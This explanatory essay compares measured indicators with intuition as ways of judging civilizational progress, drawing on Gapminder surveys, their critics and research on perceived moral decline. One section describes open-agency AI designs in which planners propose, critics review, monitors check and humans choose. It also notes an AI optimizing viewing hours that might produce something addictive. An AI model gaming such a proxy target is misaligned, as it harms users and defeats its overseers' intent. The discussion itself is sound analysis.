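# Do measured indicators judge civilizational progress better than intuition?

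## What does it mean to judge progress by indicators or by intuition?

Civilizational progress is improvement in how people live that spans whole societies and lasts for generations. People commonly judge whether it has happened in two ways. One is to use an indicator, a quantity measured the same way over time and taken as a sign of how well a society is doing, such as the share of children who die before age five. The other is to rely on intuition, an unaided judgment based on experience, memory, conversation and the news. The two often disagree. Long-term data on health and income show large gains, while many people believe the world is getting worse.

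In 1921 the Italian statistician Alfredo Niceforo published a book of numerical indices of civilization and progress, which Noll (2004), in *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research*, considers an early forerunner of social indicators research. Niceforo already doubted that better living conditions would make people any happier. The term "social indicator" originated in the United States in the mid-1960s, when NASA wanted to know what side effects its space program might have on American society and found hardly any suitable data. Raymond Bauer, who directed the project, defined social indicators as evidence that lets people assess where they stand "with respect to our values and goals". The economist Mancur Olson soon defined an indicator more strictly, as a direct measure of welfare, so that people are better off if it moves in the right direction "while other things remain equal".

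Both definitions necessarily mention values or welfare, because a falling number is good news only to someone who already believes that less of what it measures is better.

Under-five mortality is a good example to start from, because almost everyone does hold that. UNICEF's *Indicator 3.2.1*, the technical definition behind one of the United Nations' development targets, describes it as the probability that a child born in a given year would die before age five, per 1,000 live births, if the death rates of that year applied throughout. The "if" matters. Statisticians cannot wait five years to learn what becomes of this year's newborns, so they take the risks that children of each age face now and run an imaginary newborn through all of them in turn:

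under-five mortality = 1,000 × [1 − (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)]

Here q₀ is the chance of dying before the first birthday, q₁ is the chance that a child who has reached the first birthday dies before the second, and so on. The product in the brackets is the chance of surviving all five years. According to UNICEF's *Child survival*, the worldwide result fell from 93.5 in 1990, or one child in 11, to 37.4 in 2024, or one in 27.

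People take the under-five mortality rate as a sign of much more than the deaths it counts. Children mostly die young where vaccines, treatment for infections or adequate food are missing, and Exemplars in Global Health's *Under-Five Mortality* notes that such deaths usually reflect several failures of a health system at once. The rate is therefore often used as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for social and economic development in general, which is harder to measure. In its 2016 report on the world's children, UNICEF also preferred it because it measures an end result, while the number of doctors and the rate of school enrolment measure only means. But the wider conclusion is still an inference. A government could vaccinate every infant and also jail its critics. The fall in the death rate would be real, but anyone who read it as a sign of general improvement would be misled.

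### Intuitions about facts and intuitions about value

In these debates, "intuition" can mean a judgment about facts or a judgment about value, and much confusion comes from conflating the two. An intuition about facts is an unaided impression of how things are or how they have changed, such as that poverty is rising or that wars kill more people than they used to, and data can show whether it is right. An intuition about value is an unaided judgment that one way of life is better or worse than another, such as that people lose something important when they no longer know their neighbours. Two people can accept every figure about neighbours and still disagree about how much knowing them matters, so data alone cannot refute this kind of intuition.

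Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the normative question of what a theory of progress takes human well-being to be from the questions of what causes improvement and what evidence supports that causal account. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology and industry, combines the two sides in one question: "given a standard of value, are things getting better?" Measurement can help answer that question once a standard is chosen, but the standard itself has to come from somewhere else.

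A sentence like "the world is getting worse" usually contains both kinds of intuition, and they can be hard to separate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known defender of the view that the world has improved, has had to answer both. To critics who held that modern societies drive people to despair, Pinker (2019), in *Enlightenment Wars*, replied that the worldwide suicide rate had fallen by 38 percent since 1994. Data are the right sort of answer here because the complaint includes a claim about what is happening to people. Another critic, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, faulted Pinker for overlooking the benefits of small-town life. Pinker pointed to the conformity of small towns and their restrictions on women, and argued that a woman who can now choose between the village and a scientific career is better off for having the choice. Many readers will agree, but this argument depends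 on how they weigh autonomy against closeness, which data can't settle.

Evidence that people are wrong about facts is not automatically evidence that they are wrong about value. Someone who believes that child deaths are rising has an outdated picture of the world, quite possibly because the news reports disasters but rarely their absence. That mistake doesn't show that they misjudge a life they know at first hand. It would undermine their judgment only if the judgment depended on it, as when someone condemns modern medicine because they believe it has failed to save children.

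Intuitions about value can still be criticized. If a person approves of an outcome under one description and rejects the same outcome under another, they must give up at least one of those judgments, and we can see this without outside statistics. But this criticism is about inconsistency, and showing that people have often been wrong about facts doesn't show that their values are inconsistent.

### The case for the data, and three kinds of critic

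Hans Rosling, Max Roser and Pinker are often cited in support of judging progress by indicators. Rosling, a Swedish physician who died in 2017, founded Gapminder with members of his family to replace what it calls misconceptions with a "fact-based worldview". In its tests, people consistently judge global trends to be worse than they are. Roser, an economist, started Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run data on health, income, violence and other topics. It supplied many of the charts in Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. None of the three claims that progress must continue. According to The New York Review of Books, Rosling preferred to be called a "possibilist", someone who neither hopes nor fears without reason, rather than an optimist.

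Pinker put the shared argument most compactly in a reply to the philosopher John Gray. Everyone agrees, Pinker wrote, that life is better than death, health than sickness, prosperity than privation, freedom than tyranny and peace than war. These can all be measured, Pinker argued, and if the measurements go up over time, "that's progress". On this view, anyone who says "more" or "less" is making a claim about numbers and should be willing to look at them. Pinker states the value premises openly, which is a strength of the argument. Those premises are also where it is most open to criticism, because agreeing that each item on the list is good does not settle how to trade one against another or whether the list is complete.

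Some critics dispute the numbers. Scientific American's *Steven Pinker, John Gray and the End of War* describes a 2015 essay in which Gray called Pinker's statistics on violence "murky" and said that they leave out many casualties. The anthropologist David Graeber thought it "highly unlikely" that the published declines in poverty, illiteracy and child labour were right, but he had found no rebuttals and asked for some on Twitter. His doubt was an intuition about facts, and by his own admission he had no data to support it. Other challenges are far better grounded, such as those about where a poverty line should lie or how much can be inferred from a few peaceful decades about the risk of a great war. These need to be answered separately for each data series.

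Others accept the figures but object to how they were selected. In *Unenlightened thinking*, Gray (2018) asked whether the millions in American prisons count in the sum that shows freedom increasing, and how much weight should go to animals in factory farms. *Enlightenment, what enlightenment?* quotes a review in which the historian Samuel Moyn complained that Pinker does not take the risk of major catastrophes seriously. Graphs of the past do not show catastrophes that might still happen. Pinker has conceded that *Enlightenment Now* perhaps should have plotted the loss of biodiversity and the state of fresh water, but he maintains that its main measures are the ones on which thinkers about progress agree.

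Gray also belongs to a more radical group, which doubts that anyone can count progress at all. In *An illusion with a future* (2004), he called the belief that ethics and politics can advance as science does a matter of faith. He does not deny that life can improve, but argues in a passage quoted by E-International Relations that such gains do not accumulate as knowledge does, since people win freedom and lose it again. If he is right, a rising indicator could be accurate and still mislead those who expect the rise to continue. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a different reason for doubt in *The Limits of Data*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Institutions have to strip away context to make information that strangers can collect, compare and add up, as a teacher does in turning pages of comments on an essay into a letter grade. This removes some of what matters, and more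 data of the same sort will not bring it back.

*A Working Definition of Moral Progress* offers a modest defence of measurement against this group. It proposes that measures of a population's welfare can be useful without being the same thing as moral progress, as long as they reliably accompany it and people from rival ethical traditions can accept them as a sign of it. How reliably they accompany it is partly a factual matter, but checking this requires some independent view of what moral progress is.

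### Why the question arises for AI

People who distrust a graph about the past can at least look for themselves by reading diaries, visiting villages or talking to old people. Those who must approve a plan have less evidence because the outcome does not exist yet, and AI could make their position much harder.

The setting comes from the researcher Eric Drexler's open agency model. It divides planning and action into separate roles, whereas much writing about dangerous AI imagines a single system that forms its own goals, makes plans in private and acts on them. In Drexler's model, some AI systems generate many different plans on request, most of which nobody uses. Other systems compare and criticise the plans to help with the selection. Still others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results. Drexler writes of combining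 this with "human guidance" but does not specify who makes the final decision. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a related draft by the researcher known as davidad, the people with a stake in the decision receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and then decide collectively whether to go ahead. In the version that matters for judging progress, an AI system called the planner proposes plans, other systems criticise them, and humans choose.

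Drexler says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles, so splitting them up does not make the systems weaker. Suppose a planner far more capable than the people who judge its work proposes to rebuild a country's economy, medicine and cities over fifty years. Drexler expects plans to be readable by humans only "with caveats", and says that poorly explained ones are good candidates for rejection. But people might be able to read every line of a plan and still be unable to imagine its result. A clerk in 1750 with a full technical description of a modern city could have checked the arithmetic but would have had little idea what living there was like.

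Such judges would have little of either kind of intuition. They could not form a reliable impression of what would happen, and they would need some picture of a life to have an intuition about its value. They might still be able to read a few forecasts: under-five mortality at 2 per 1,000, nobody in extreme poverty, no deaths in war. In the draft, which he has since marked as largely outdated, Davidad already wanted to rely less on unaided judgment. He called humans' informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent". He proposed something close to an indicator with a minimum value: a formal guarantee of minimum conditions, such as everyone keeping access to resources sufficient for at least their previous standard of living.

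### Three tests for an indicator

An indicator can contribute to such a decision, or to a judgment of the past, to the extent that it is accurate, covers what matters, and stays informative when people use it to choose between plans.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these. According to Noll, the planning scholar Judith Innes held that indicators used in public decisions should rest on methods that measure what they are supposed to measure, without hidden bias. Even child mortality is hard to measure accurately. Only around 60 countries register births and deaths well enough to count them directly. In most poorer countries, surveys ask women how many of their children have survived, and statisticians fit a curve to the answers. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the twenty countries with the highest rates had 44 percent of the world's under-five deaths in 2024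 but account for only 11 percent of the data points since 1990. In an AI's plan, however, the number is a forecast, so its accuracy depends on whoever made it.

An accurate indicator can still leave out something important. Nguyen's example is a campaign to make patients eat much less saturated fat. The benefits appear in the data because heart attacks and lifespans are easy to record, but the loss of a cuisine and of the daily pleasure people took in it does not. Olson's condition that other things remain equal is therefore demanding, since a better figure means a better life only if nothing equally important has worsened without being measured. Checking this takes a factual judgment about what has worsened and a value judgment about how much it matters, so coverage is the test that involves both kinds of intuition.

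The last test is whether an indicator works as a target. It is the least obvious test, because an indicator can pass the other two as a description and still fail this one. Nguyen once asked researchers building an AI to make "good art" how they had defined it. They had used Netflix data on viewing hours. Viewing hours may well reflect quality to some extent among films that people made for all sorts of reasons. But a system that searches for whatever raises viewing hours most isn't limited to such films, and Nguyen worried that it would end up making something addictive.

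## How wrong are people about the state of the world?

Much of the evidence that people's unaided impressions of the world are wrong comes from quizzes like the one Hans Rosling gave to students. Lumley (2013) recounts in *What you do know that ain't so* that in 2006 Rosling showed students at Sweden's Karolinska Institute five pairs of countries, such as Sri Lanka and Turkey, and asked which had the higher child mortality. In every pair, one rate was at least double the other. The students averaged fewer than two correct answers, while guessing at random would have averaged two and a half.

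Gapminder later tested the general public in its Misconception Study 2017 (Gapminder, 2017), which had twelve questions with three possible answers each. The polling companies Ipsos MORI and Novus put the questions to online panels in fourteen rich countries. Ipsos MORI questioned 10,024 adults in twelve of these, and Novus questioned about 2,200 more in Norway and Finland. One question was whether the share of the world's people in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the past twenty years. The correct answer was that it had almost halved. Random guessing would average four correct answers out of twelve, but respondents averaged 2.2. Only 10 percent got more than four right, and 15 percent got every question wrong. Gapminder said that chimpanzees choosing at random would have done better.

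The results are very far from what random choice would produce. Someone who guesses has a two-thirds chance of getting each question wrong, so the chance of getting all twelve wrong is

(2/3)¹² = 4,096/531,441 ≈ 0.8 percent

The observed share was nearly twenty times that. At the other end of the scale, about 37 percent of people guessing at random would get five or more right, but only 10 percent did.

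Ignorance alone can't explain scores this low. Suppose that a share *k* of people know the answer to a question and everyone else guesses among three options. The share who get it right is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/3, which is never less than a third. A lower score means that something is drawing people towards the wrong answers, probably a false belief that many of them share. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) found a similar pattern in a physics test about force and motion. On the questions that students did worst on, about 89 percent of the wrong answers matched one well-documented misconception. Careless clicking can't explain the low scores either, since random answers would have pulled Gapminder's average up towards four.

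Later studies gave similar results. For its *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020), Gapminder asked 1,036 people in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland 18 questions related to the United Nations' development goals. They averaged 3.2 correct answers, while random guessing would average six. Five percent got all 18 wrong, compared with about one in 1,500 people guessing at random. In the *Refugee Misconception Study 2023* (2023), people in seven countries averaged 2.1 correct answers out of nine, while guessing would average three. Those who wanted their country to take in more refugees did about as badly as those who wanted fewer, so political leanings don't seem to explain the errors.

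### The trouble with the middle answer

Scores can also fall below chance without a shared false belief. On nine of the twelve questions from 2017, the answers formed a scale and the correct one was at one end. People who have no idea often avoid extremes, and on these questions doing so would guarantee a wrong answer.

Ipsos' *Mind the Gap* (2017), which breaks down the answers from its twelve countries, suggests that some respondents chose the middle answer because they were unsure. Asked whether 20, 50 or 80 percent of people in the world had some access to electricity, 58 percent chose 50, and 21 percent chose each of the other answers. The correct answer was 80. This looks more like hedging than a firm belief that most people lack electricity. The middle answer was the most popular on five of the nine questions. Hedging could have distorted the results of the 2020 study even more, because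 the correct answer was at one end on all sixteen questions that had a scale. Anyone who always chose the middle would have got all sixteen wrong, so the share of people with no correct answers is weaker evidence of false beliefs than it first appears.

Other results are much harder to explain away. Asked how extreme poverty had changed, 61 percent chose "almost doubled" although "more or less the same" was available, and only 7 percent were right. Sixty percent thought that just one girl in five finishes primary school in low-income countries, when the correct answer was three in five. Asked where most of the world's people live, 71 percent chose low-income countries, although "middle income countries" was both the correct answer and the middle option. Many people in rich countries evidently believe that most of humanity is very poor and that poverty is spreading.

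A pilot study that Gapminder ran in 2021 supports this. People in Britain, Japan and Brazil estimated vaccination, primary schooling and access to electricity in each of 197 countries, choosing from seven answers. They were roughly right about Western countries but underestimated the rest by 52 percent on average. In Peru, for example, the true figures were between 90 and 99 percent, near the top of the scale as in the West, so a preference for middle answers would have led people to underestimate both. Only about 35 people answered each question in each of the three countries, and Gapminder discarded roughly 70 percent of the raw responses as random clicking. The score of any single country is therefore unreliable, though the gap between the West and the rest is large.

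### Beliefs about poverty and child deaths

Other organisations besides Gapminder have found that people are mistaken about poverty. Our World in Data's *Most of us are wrong about how the world has changed* (2018) presents an Ipsos survey of 26,489 people in 28 countries, commissioned by the Gates Foundation. When asked whether the share of people in extreme poverty had risen, fallen or stayed the same over twenty years, 52 percent said that it had risen, and only one in five knew that it had fallen. According to KFF's *Most Americans Believe Extreme Poverty Remained Same, Worsened Over Past 20 Years*, a separate survey of 24 countries by the Dutch company Motivaction found that more than 90 percent of its American respondents believed that the number of extremely poor people had not fallen.

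People did better on child mortality. In the Ipsos survey, 39 percent knew that it had declined in developing regions. That is low for one of the largest improvements on record, but it is better than the third expected from guessing, so people do not score worse than chimpanzees on every important trend.

Max Roser points out in the Our World in Data article that people were more often right in countries that had been poor in 1990. He remarks that few Senegalese or Kenyans would learn anything new from his charts. Gapminder's more recent figures for its poverty question only partly support the natural conclusion that people know about progress when they have lived through it. Gapminder reports that 48 percent of people in China answered wrongly, compared with 92 percent in the United States and 98 percent in Hungary. But the share was also 92 percent in Egypt, 94 percent in Mexico and 95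 percent in Colombia. Online panels are a further problem because they miss people in poorer countries who have no internet access.

Teaching may matter as well. Swedes and Norwegians did best on the poverty question in 2017, with 25 percent answering correctly. Ola Rosling (2017), Hans Rosling's son and a co-founder of Gapminder, reported that 46 percent of those Swedes said they had learned the answer from "Rosling" or "Gapminder".

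### Did Rosling select the good news?

The 2017 survey had a thirteenth question, on whether climate experts expect the planet to get warmer. Gapminder left it out of the score because 87 percent answered it correctly. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 expected from guessing. But the omission reflects Gapminder's method, which is to test the public to find out which global trends and proportions most people get wrong. This is a sensible way to look for misconceptions, but the resulting scores don't measure how much people know about the world in general.

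The choice of subjects is also open to criticism. Frank Götmark, of the Overpopulation Project, counted eleven questions about people and only two about the environment among the thirteen. The same questions appear in *Factfulness*, the 2018 book by Hans Rosling, Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund. One of the two environmental questions was whether tigers, giant pandas and black rhinos had become more endangered since 1996. None of them had, and only 9 percent of the people Ipsos polled knew it. Götmark calls the question deceptive because these three animals receive special protection while thousands of other species are threatened. Someone who correctly believed that wildlife was in decline would probably have got it wrong.

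The Swedish academic Christian Berggren extended the complaint to all of *Factfulness* in Quillette's *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling* (2018). He wrote that the book has many graphs of bad things declining and good things increasing, but "not a single graph of bad things on the rise". It has a graph of falling oil spills but none of plastic building up in the oceans, and a graph of falling hunger but none of spreading obesity. It charts the decline in sulphur dioxide per person, but not deaths from air pollution in India, which rose by half between 1990 and 2017, to an estimated 1.1 million. Berggren credited the book with giving a better picture of global poverty. He objected to its claim to describe the world "and how it really is", and said the selection would have been less disturbing in a book that was openly about positive changes.

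Joanna Szurmak and Pierre Desrochers replied to Berggren in Quillette. According to his account in *Population and Policy* (Quillette, 2018), they labelled him an "eco-pessimist" and argued that markets clean up pollution unprompted because waste has commercial value. Berggren responded that polluting often costs a producer almost nothing and society a great deal. Their dispute is about the causes of pollution and its remedies, and does not affect the charge of selection.

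Ola Rosling's replies are more to the point. In The Guardian's *The scientists with reasons to be cheerful* (2015), he had already denied that Gapminder presented good news: "It's just news." He said it only seemed good because people's default view was so negative. When Götmark and his colleagues proposed some gloomier questions in The Overpopulation Project's *Can the book "Factfulness" be improved?*, Rosling welcomed them in the comments and said that the aim was to draw attention to any large neglected fact, "Good or bad". He also noted a flaw in the question about what share of fish stocks had collapsed or been overexploited by 2010. The correct answer, 34 percent, was the highest option, so the question could not show whether people thought the figure was even higher.

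He was right, and Gapminder's own questions have the same flaw. In the questions on vaccination and electricity, the correct answer, 80 percent, is also the highest option, so nobody can be too optimistic, and the test identifies pessimists far more easily than optimists. The 2020 study did find some overly optimistic answers, mostly about the environment. A majority underestimated how much of the world's energy still comes from coal, oil and gas, which was about 81 percent.

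Berggren's examples don't make it true that extreme poverty had doubled, but they do bear on what people mean when they say the world is getting worse. In the Ipsos poll, 64 percent said it was getting worse and 6 percent said it was getting better. In ten of the twelve countries, climate change was the issue people most often ranked first as needing more attention from world leaders. Some of the 64 percent may have known that warming was continuing and given it more weight than anything on Gapminder's list. If so, they were making a value judgment, which a quiz about facts cannot disprove.

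### Near and far

People are much more positive about change closer to home. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2017), 65 percent of Germans and Japanese said that life in their country was better for people like them than it had been fifty years earlier. In the Ipsos poll of the same year, only 6 percent of Germans and 3 percent of Japanese thought that the world was getting better. The two answers are compatible, because the Pew question also covers half a century, while the Ipsos question is about the present direction. But the contrast is so large that general gloominess is unlikely to fully explain the negative views of the world.

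Living in a country doesn't teach people how common its problems are, though, and they overestimate some and underestimate others. Gapminder's *European Health Misconception Study 2019* (2019) found that people in Germany, Britain and France thought childhood obesity in Europe was more common than it is. Ipsos' *Our misperceptions about crime and violence, sex, climate change, the economy* found that people across 13 countries guessed that 39 percent of women in their own country had experienced sexual harassment, while the actual average was 60 percent. Men's guesses were lower than women's.

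### When the right answers change

The newest study on Gapminder's list dates from June 2023, but Gapminder has continued to revise its questions. The one on extreme poverty now uses the $3-a-day line that the World Bank adopted in June 2025. The correct answer is now that the share of people in extreme poverty more than halved, from 28 percent in 2005 to 10 percent in 2025. A twenty-year comparison can hide a slowdown in the last few years. The refugee figure has worsened, from about 0.4 percent of the world's population in the 2020 test to 0.6 percent in Gapminder's current *Survey Results*.

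Some improving trends have stalled or reversed. In 2017 the Swedish economist Andreas Bergh chose 19 indicators to sum up the message of Rosling and two other writers on progress, Matt Ridley and Johan Norberg. All 19 were then improving. Bergh (2024) checked them again in *Blir världen fortfarande bättre?* ("Is the world still getting better?"). Infant mortality was still falling, and literacy and access to drinking water were still rising. But undernourishment had risen during the pandemic and not come down, child labour had stopped declining, armed conflicts had increased, and a shrinking share of people lived in democracies. On those four subjects, someone who ignored the data and always assumed the worst would now be closer to the truth than someone who still relied on the 2017 trends.

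## Why do people see decline where measurements show none?

Psychologists have closely studied the habit of assuming the worst as it appears in beliefs about morality. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) argued that people all over the world mistakenly think others are becoming less kind and honest, and that ordinary quirks of attention and memory could explain the mistake. Their evidence that people hold this belief is overwhelming, but critics have concentrated on the weaker evidence that it is false.

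### Seventy years of reported decline

The two psychologists searched the archives of major polling organisations for questions about whether other people's morality had changed. They found 177, which pollsters had asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of these questions, a majority said that morality had declined. The year of the survey made no detectable difference, so Americans were about as likely to report decline in the 1950s as in the 2010s. Majorities also saw decline on 86 percent of another 58 questions, asked in 59 other countries. People did make exceptions. For example, 59 percent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and half said the same about gay people.

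Old polls show how many people see a decline but not how large they think it is. So in 2020 Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 698 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from one to seven. The average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In another survey, 347 people rated their contemporaries 0.92 points lower than people in the year they themselves were born. Older respondents reported a larger total drop than younger ones only because they were looking back over more years, and the drop per year was the same at every age. When asked in a further survey where the decline came from, people attributed it both to individuals getting worse as they aged and to the young being worse than the old people they replaced.

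Anderson (2025), in *Replication of “The Illusion of Moral Decline” by Mastroianni & Gilbert*, repeated the survey about birth years on a different online platform. The 86 participants in this student project rated people today 1.08 points lower than people in the participants' birth years, and 0.81 points lower than people when the participants were about 20. In the original study, the drops were 0.92 and 0.61. The sample was small, but belief in moral decline seems easy to find. The survey could not show whether that belief is true.

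To test whether people had become less decent, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for survey questions that asked about people's own time without comparing it to the past. Pollsters had asked people whether others had treated them with respect the day before, whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, or whether anyone had mugged or assaulted them in the past year. If people were becoming less decent, those surveyed in 2015 should have given gloomier answers than those surveyed in 1995. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 such questions, which 4,483,136 people had answered between 1965 and 2020. The answers barely changed over that time, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variance in individual answers. In 33 samples from outside the United States, with another 7.4 million people, it explained less than 0.2 percent.

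One worry is that the meaning of words changes along with behaviour. People in Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, although there was far more of it in 2022. Similarly, people might keep calling their neighbours "honest" while expecting less of them. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, and that "stranger" and "line" have not changed meaning. They also cite a review of experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation in such games has increased since 1956, by ten percentage points according to Mastroianni's interview with Nautilus, although most people believe it has declined.

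### How an unchanging world can seem to get worse

The proposed explanation combines two well-known biases. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the media report plenty of it. But bad memories fade faster than good ones, or lose more of their emotional force. As an invented example of the combined effect, suppose that in every period a person notices six bad acts and four good ones, and by the next period has forgotten half of the bad acts and a quarter of the good.

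| | Bad acts | Good acts | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| One period ago, as remembered now | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Two periods ago, as remembered now | 1.5 | 2.25 | 60% |

The past looks better than the present even though nothing has changed, and the distant past looks better still. This agrees with another result from the old polls, in which people were more likely to see decline when the question covered a longer period.

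In this example, the impression of decline depends on people forgetting bad acts faster than good ones. Someone who noticed too many bad acts but forgot good and bad ones equally fast would have an equally low opinion of the past and the present. Unbalanced news can therefore explain why people think the world is bad, but not, by itself, why they think it is getting worse.

Mastroianni and Gilbert drew two predictions from the mechanism and tested both. One concerns people we know, whose good behaviour we see much more of. Suppose someone notices eight good acts and two bad ones among their friends in each period, and forgets at the same rates as before. They will remember six good acts and one bad one from the previous period. The share of good acts will then seem to have dropped only from 86 to 80 percent, while the surplus of good acts over bad will seem to have risen from five to six.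 The apparent decline should therefore shrink or even turn into an improvement, depending on how people weigh what they remember.

The 283 people in this study rated people in general 0.36 points lower in 2020 than in 2005, but rated those they had known throughout that period 0.23 points higher. They rated younger people who had joined their circle 0.23 points lower than older people who had left it, but the same gap among people in general was 0.44 points. However, the researchers had dropped more than two-fifths of the original 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and when they included everyone, the perceived decline among people in general was no longer statistically significant. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that people may also have other reasons to think well of their friends.

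The other prediction is that people should see no decline before their own birth, because they have no memories of that time that could fade. When 387 people rated morality at five moments, the averages were 5.05 for forty years before their birth, 5.14 for twenty years before it, 5.13 for the year of their birth, 4.96 for when they were 20, and 4.27 for 2021. People apparently think that morality held steady until about the time they were born. This is the most informative result, because it is hard to see how a real decline could begin in a different year for each person. It does not prove that uneven forgetting is the cause, however, and Mastroianni and Gilbert call their mechanism only a viable candidate.

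People can also misremember the past by filling gaps in their memory with the present. Protzko and Schooler (2022), in *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, build on their earlier finding that well-read adults are especially likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading. Adults can't accurately recall what children used to be like, so they imagine that those children were like they themselves are now. In a survey of 1,264 Americans, the less entitled people were, the more they thought that children had become entitled. But the relationship was very weak, and a similar test for self-sufficiency found none. This bias might help explain why people still looked down on the younger newcomers to their own circle.

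### Problems that seem to grow as they shrink

A different explanation is that people widen their definition of a problem as it becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students a thousand dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots steadily rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier classed as not blue. For the other students, blue dots stayed as common as before, and their judgments did not change.

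The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them for consistency. It also appeared in judgments closer to social problems. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students grew more likely to see a threat in ambiguous faces. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. Clearly unethical proposals, such as asking volunteers to lick frozen excrement, fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent. Students who saw this happen became stricter about doubtful proposals, such as giving people an itch-inducing plant and telling them it was a remedy for itching.

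This could hide progress. If assaults in a town fell from 100 to 40 a year while its residents began to count 60 threats that they would once have ignored, they would still count 100 incidents and see no improvement. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be one source of the widespread belief that the world is getting worse. They take no position on whether it is good or bad for concepts to expand. A town that takes threats seriously may well be a better town, and its residents are mistaken only if they compare the new count with the old one. An indicator with a fixed definition, such as the number of children who die before their fifth birthday, prevents that error because it counts the same thing now as it did in 1990.

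Later tests suggest the effect is less universal. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used the design of the ethics experiment and had 138 German students judge whether statements about a person described a mental illness. As clear cases became rarer, the students' concept of illness widened, but the effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.02). The psychologists estimated that a study like theirs had only about a 65 percent chance of detecting it.

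Two attempts to repeat published results failed. Clearer Thinking, which reruns psychology experiments, retested the finding that young women who see more and more thin bodies start to judge average ones as overweight. It found no significant effect among 201 women. It blames the original study's design, which it had copied. The women rarely saw bodies of the ambiguous sizes where a shift was most likely. In March 2026, a researcher reported on FORRT's page inviting replications of *Prevalence-induced concept change* that he had reproduced the coloured-dot result from the original data. But a student he supervised had failed to replicate it online with new participants, and he was looking for partners to try again.

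The effect also depends on whether people learn if they were right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells as these fell from 50 to 20 percent of the images. Participants who were told after each answer whether it was correct identified fewer doubtful cells as abnormal, the opposite of what the Harvard students did. Without feedback, their standards changed little or not at all. Their review of the research found that the widening of categories is weaker and less consistent than narrowing, and that it appears most reliably where people get no feedback, don't know how common the thing is, and have no clear standard for it. Those conditions fit everyday judgments of rudeness or disrespect rather well, but hardly apply to judging whether a child has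 died.

Culture seems to matter too. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments in which people widened their idea of "overweight" for women's bodies but not for men's. An automatic adjustment to frequency wouldn't explain that difference. Ammalainen and Eppinger report in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that older adults do not show this widening. Yet older people report as much moral decline per year as younger people, so widening definitions can't be the main reason people perceive decline.

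### Does bad news sell?

Mastroianni and Gilbert's mechanism assumes that people meet more bad behaviour than good, partly through the media. There is good evidence that negative wording can attract readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story, so only the wording could explain the difference in clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. Visitors clicked on only 1.39 percent of the headlines they saw, so a negative word earned about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared.

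Upworthy was only one site with its own style, and *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* casts doubt on how far its results apply elsewhere. The paper combines more than 150,000 headline experiments with five laboratory-style experiments on 8,369 people. Across 398 news platforms, negative headlines had no advantage on average, and their effect depended heavily on what readers were trying to achieve. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025), which followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months, also found lasting differences in individuals' taste for bad news.

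Paying writers for clicks does not necessarily make them more negative. Nickl, Hills and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) ran an experiment with 1,495 people in which some wrote headlines and others chose what to read. Paying for clicks made the headlines less complete and less faithful to the stories, but did not affect the bias towards negativity.

These experiments all compare two headlines for one story, so they leave open the larger question of which stories editors choose. Disasters make the news more readily than slow improvements do, however neutral the headline. Clicks also don't show what readers end up believing. The research on headlines therefore gives only modest support to the idea that the news makes people pessimistic, and the newest research has weakened the popular version of that idea, in which readers can't resist bad news.

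### Has anyone shown that morality did not decline?

The mechanisms would matter much less if people were right about the decline. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that Mastroianni and Gilbert had not shown them to be wrong. His first objection is that most of the polls on present behaviour start too late, because people who miss the good old days rarely mean 2000. The polls on perceived decline go back to 1949, but of the hundred or so on present behaviour, he found one that started in the 1960s and three in the 1970s. The great majority covered roughly 2000 to 2015.

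He is right that such data can't refute someone who thinks people were kinder in 1955. But the data do bear on what Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents said about 2000, 2010 and 2020. They reported a clear drop across those years, which the polls cover best. The objection therefore limits the finding to recent decades but doesn't overturn it.

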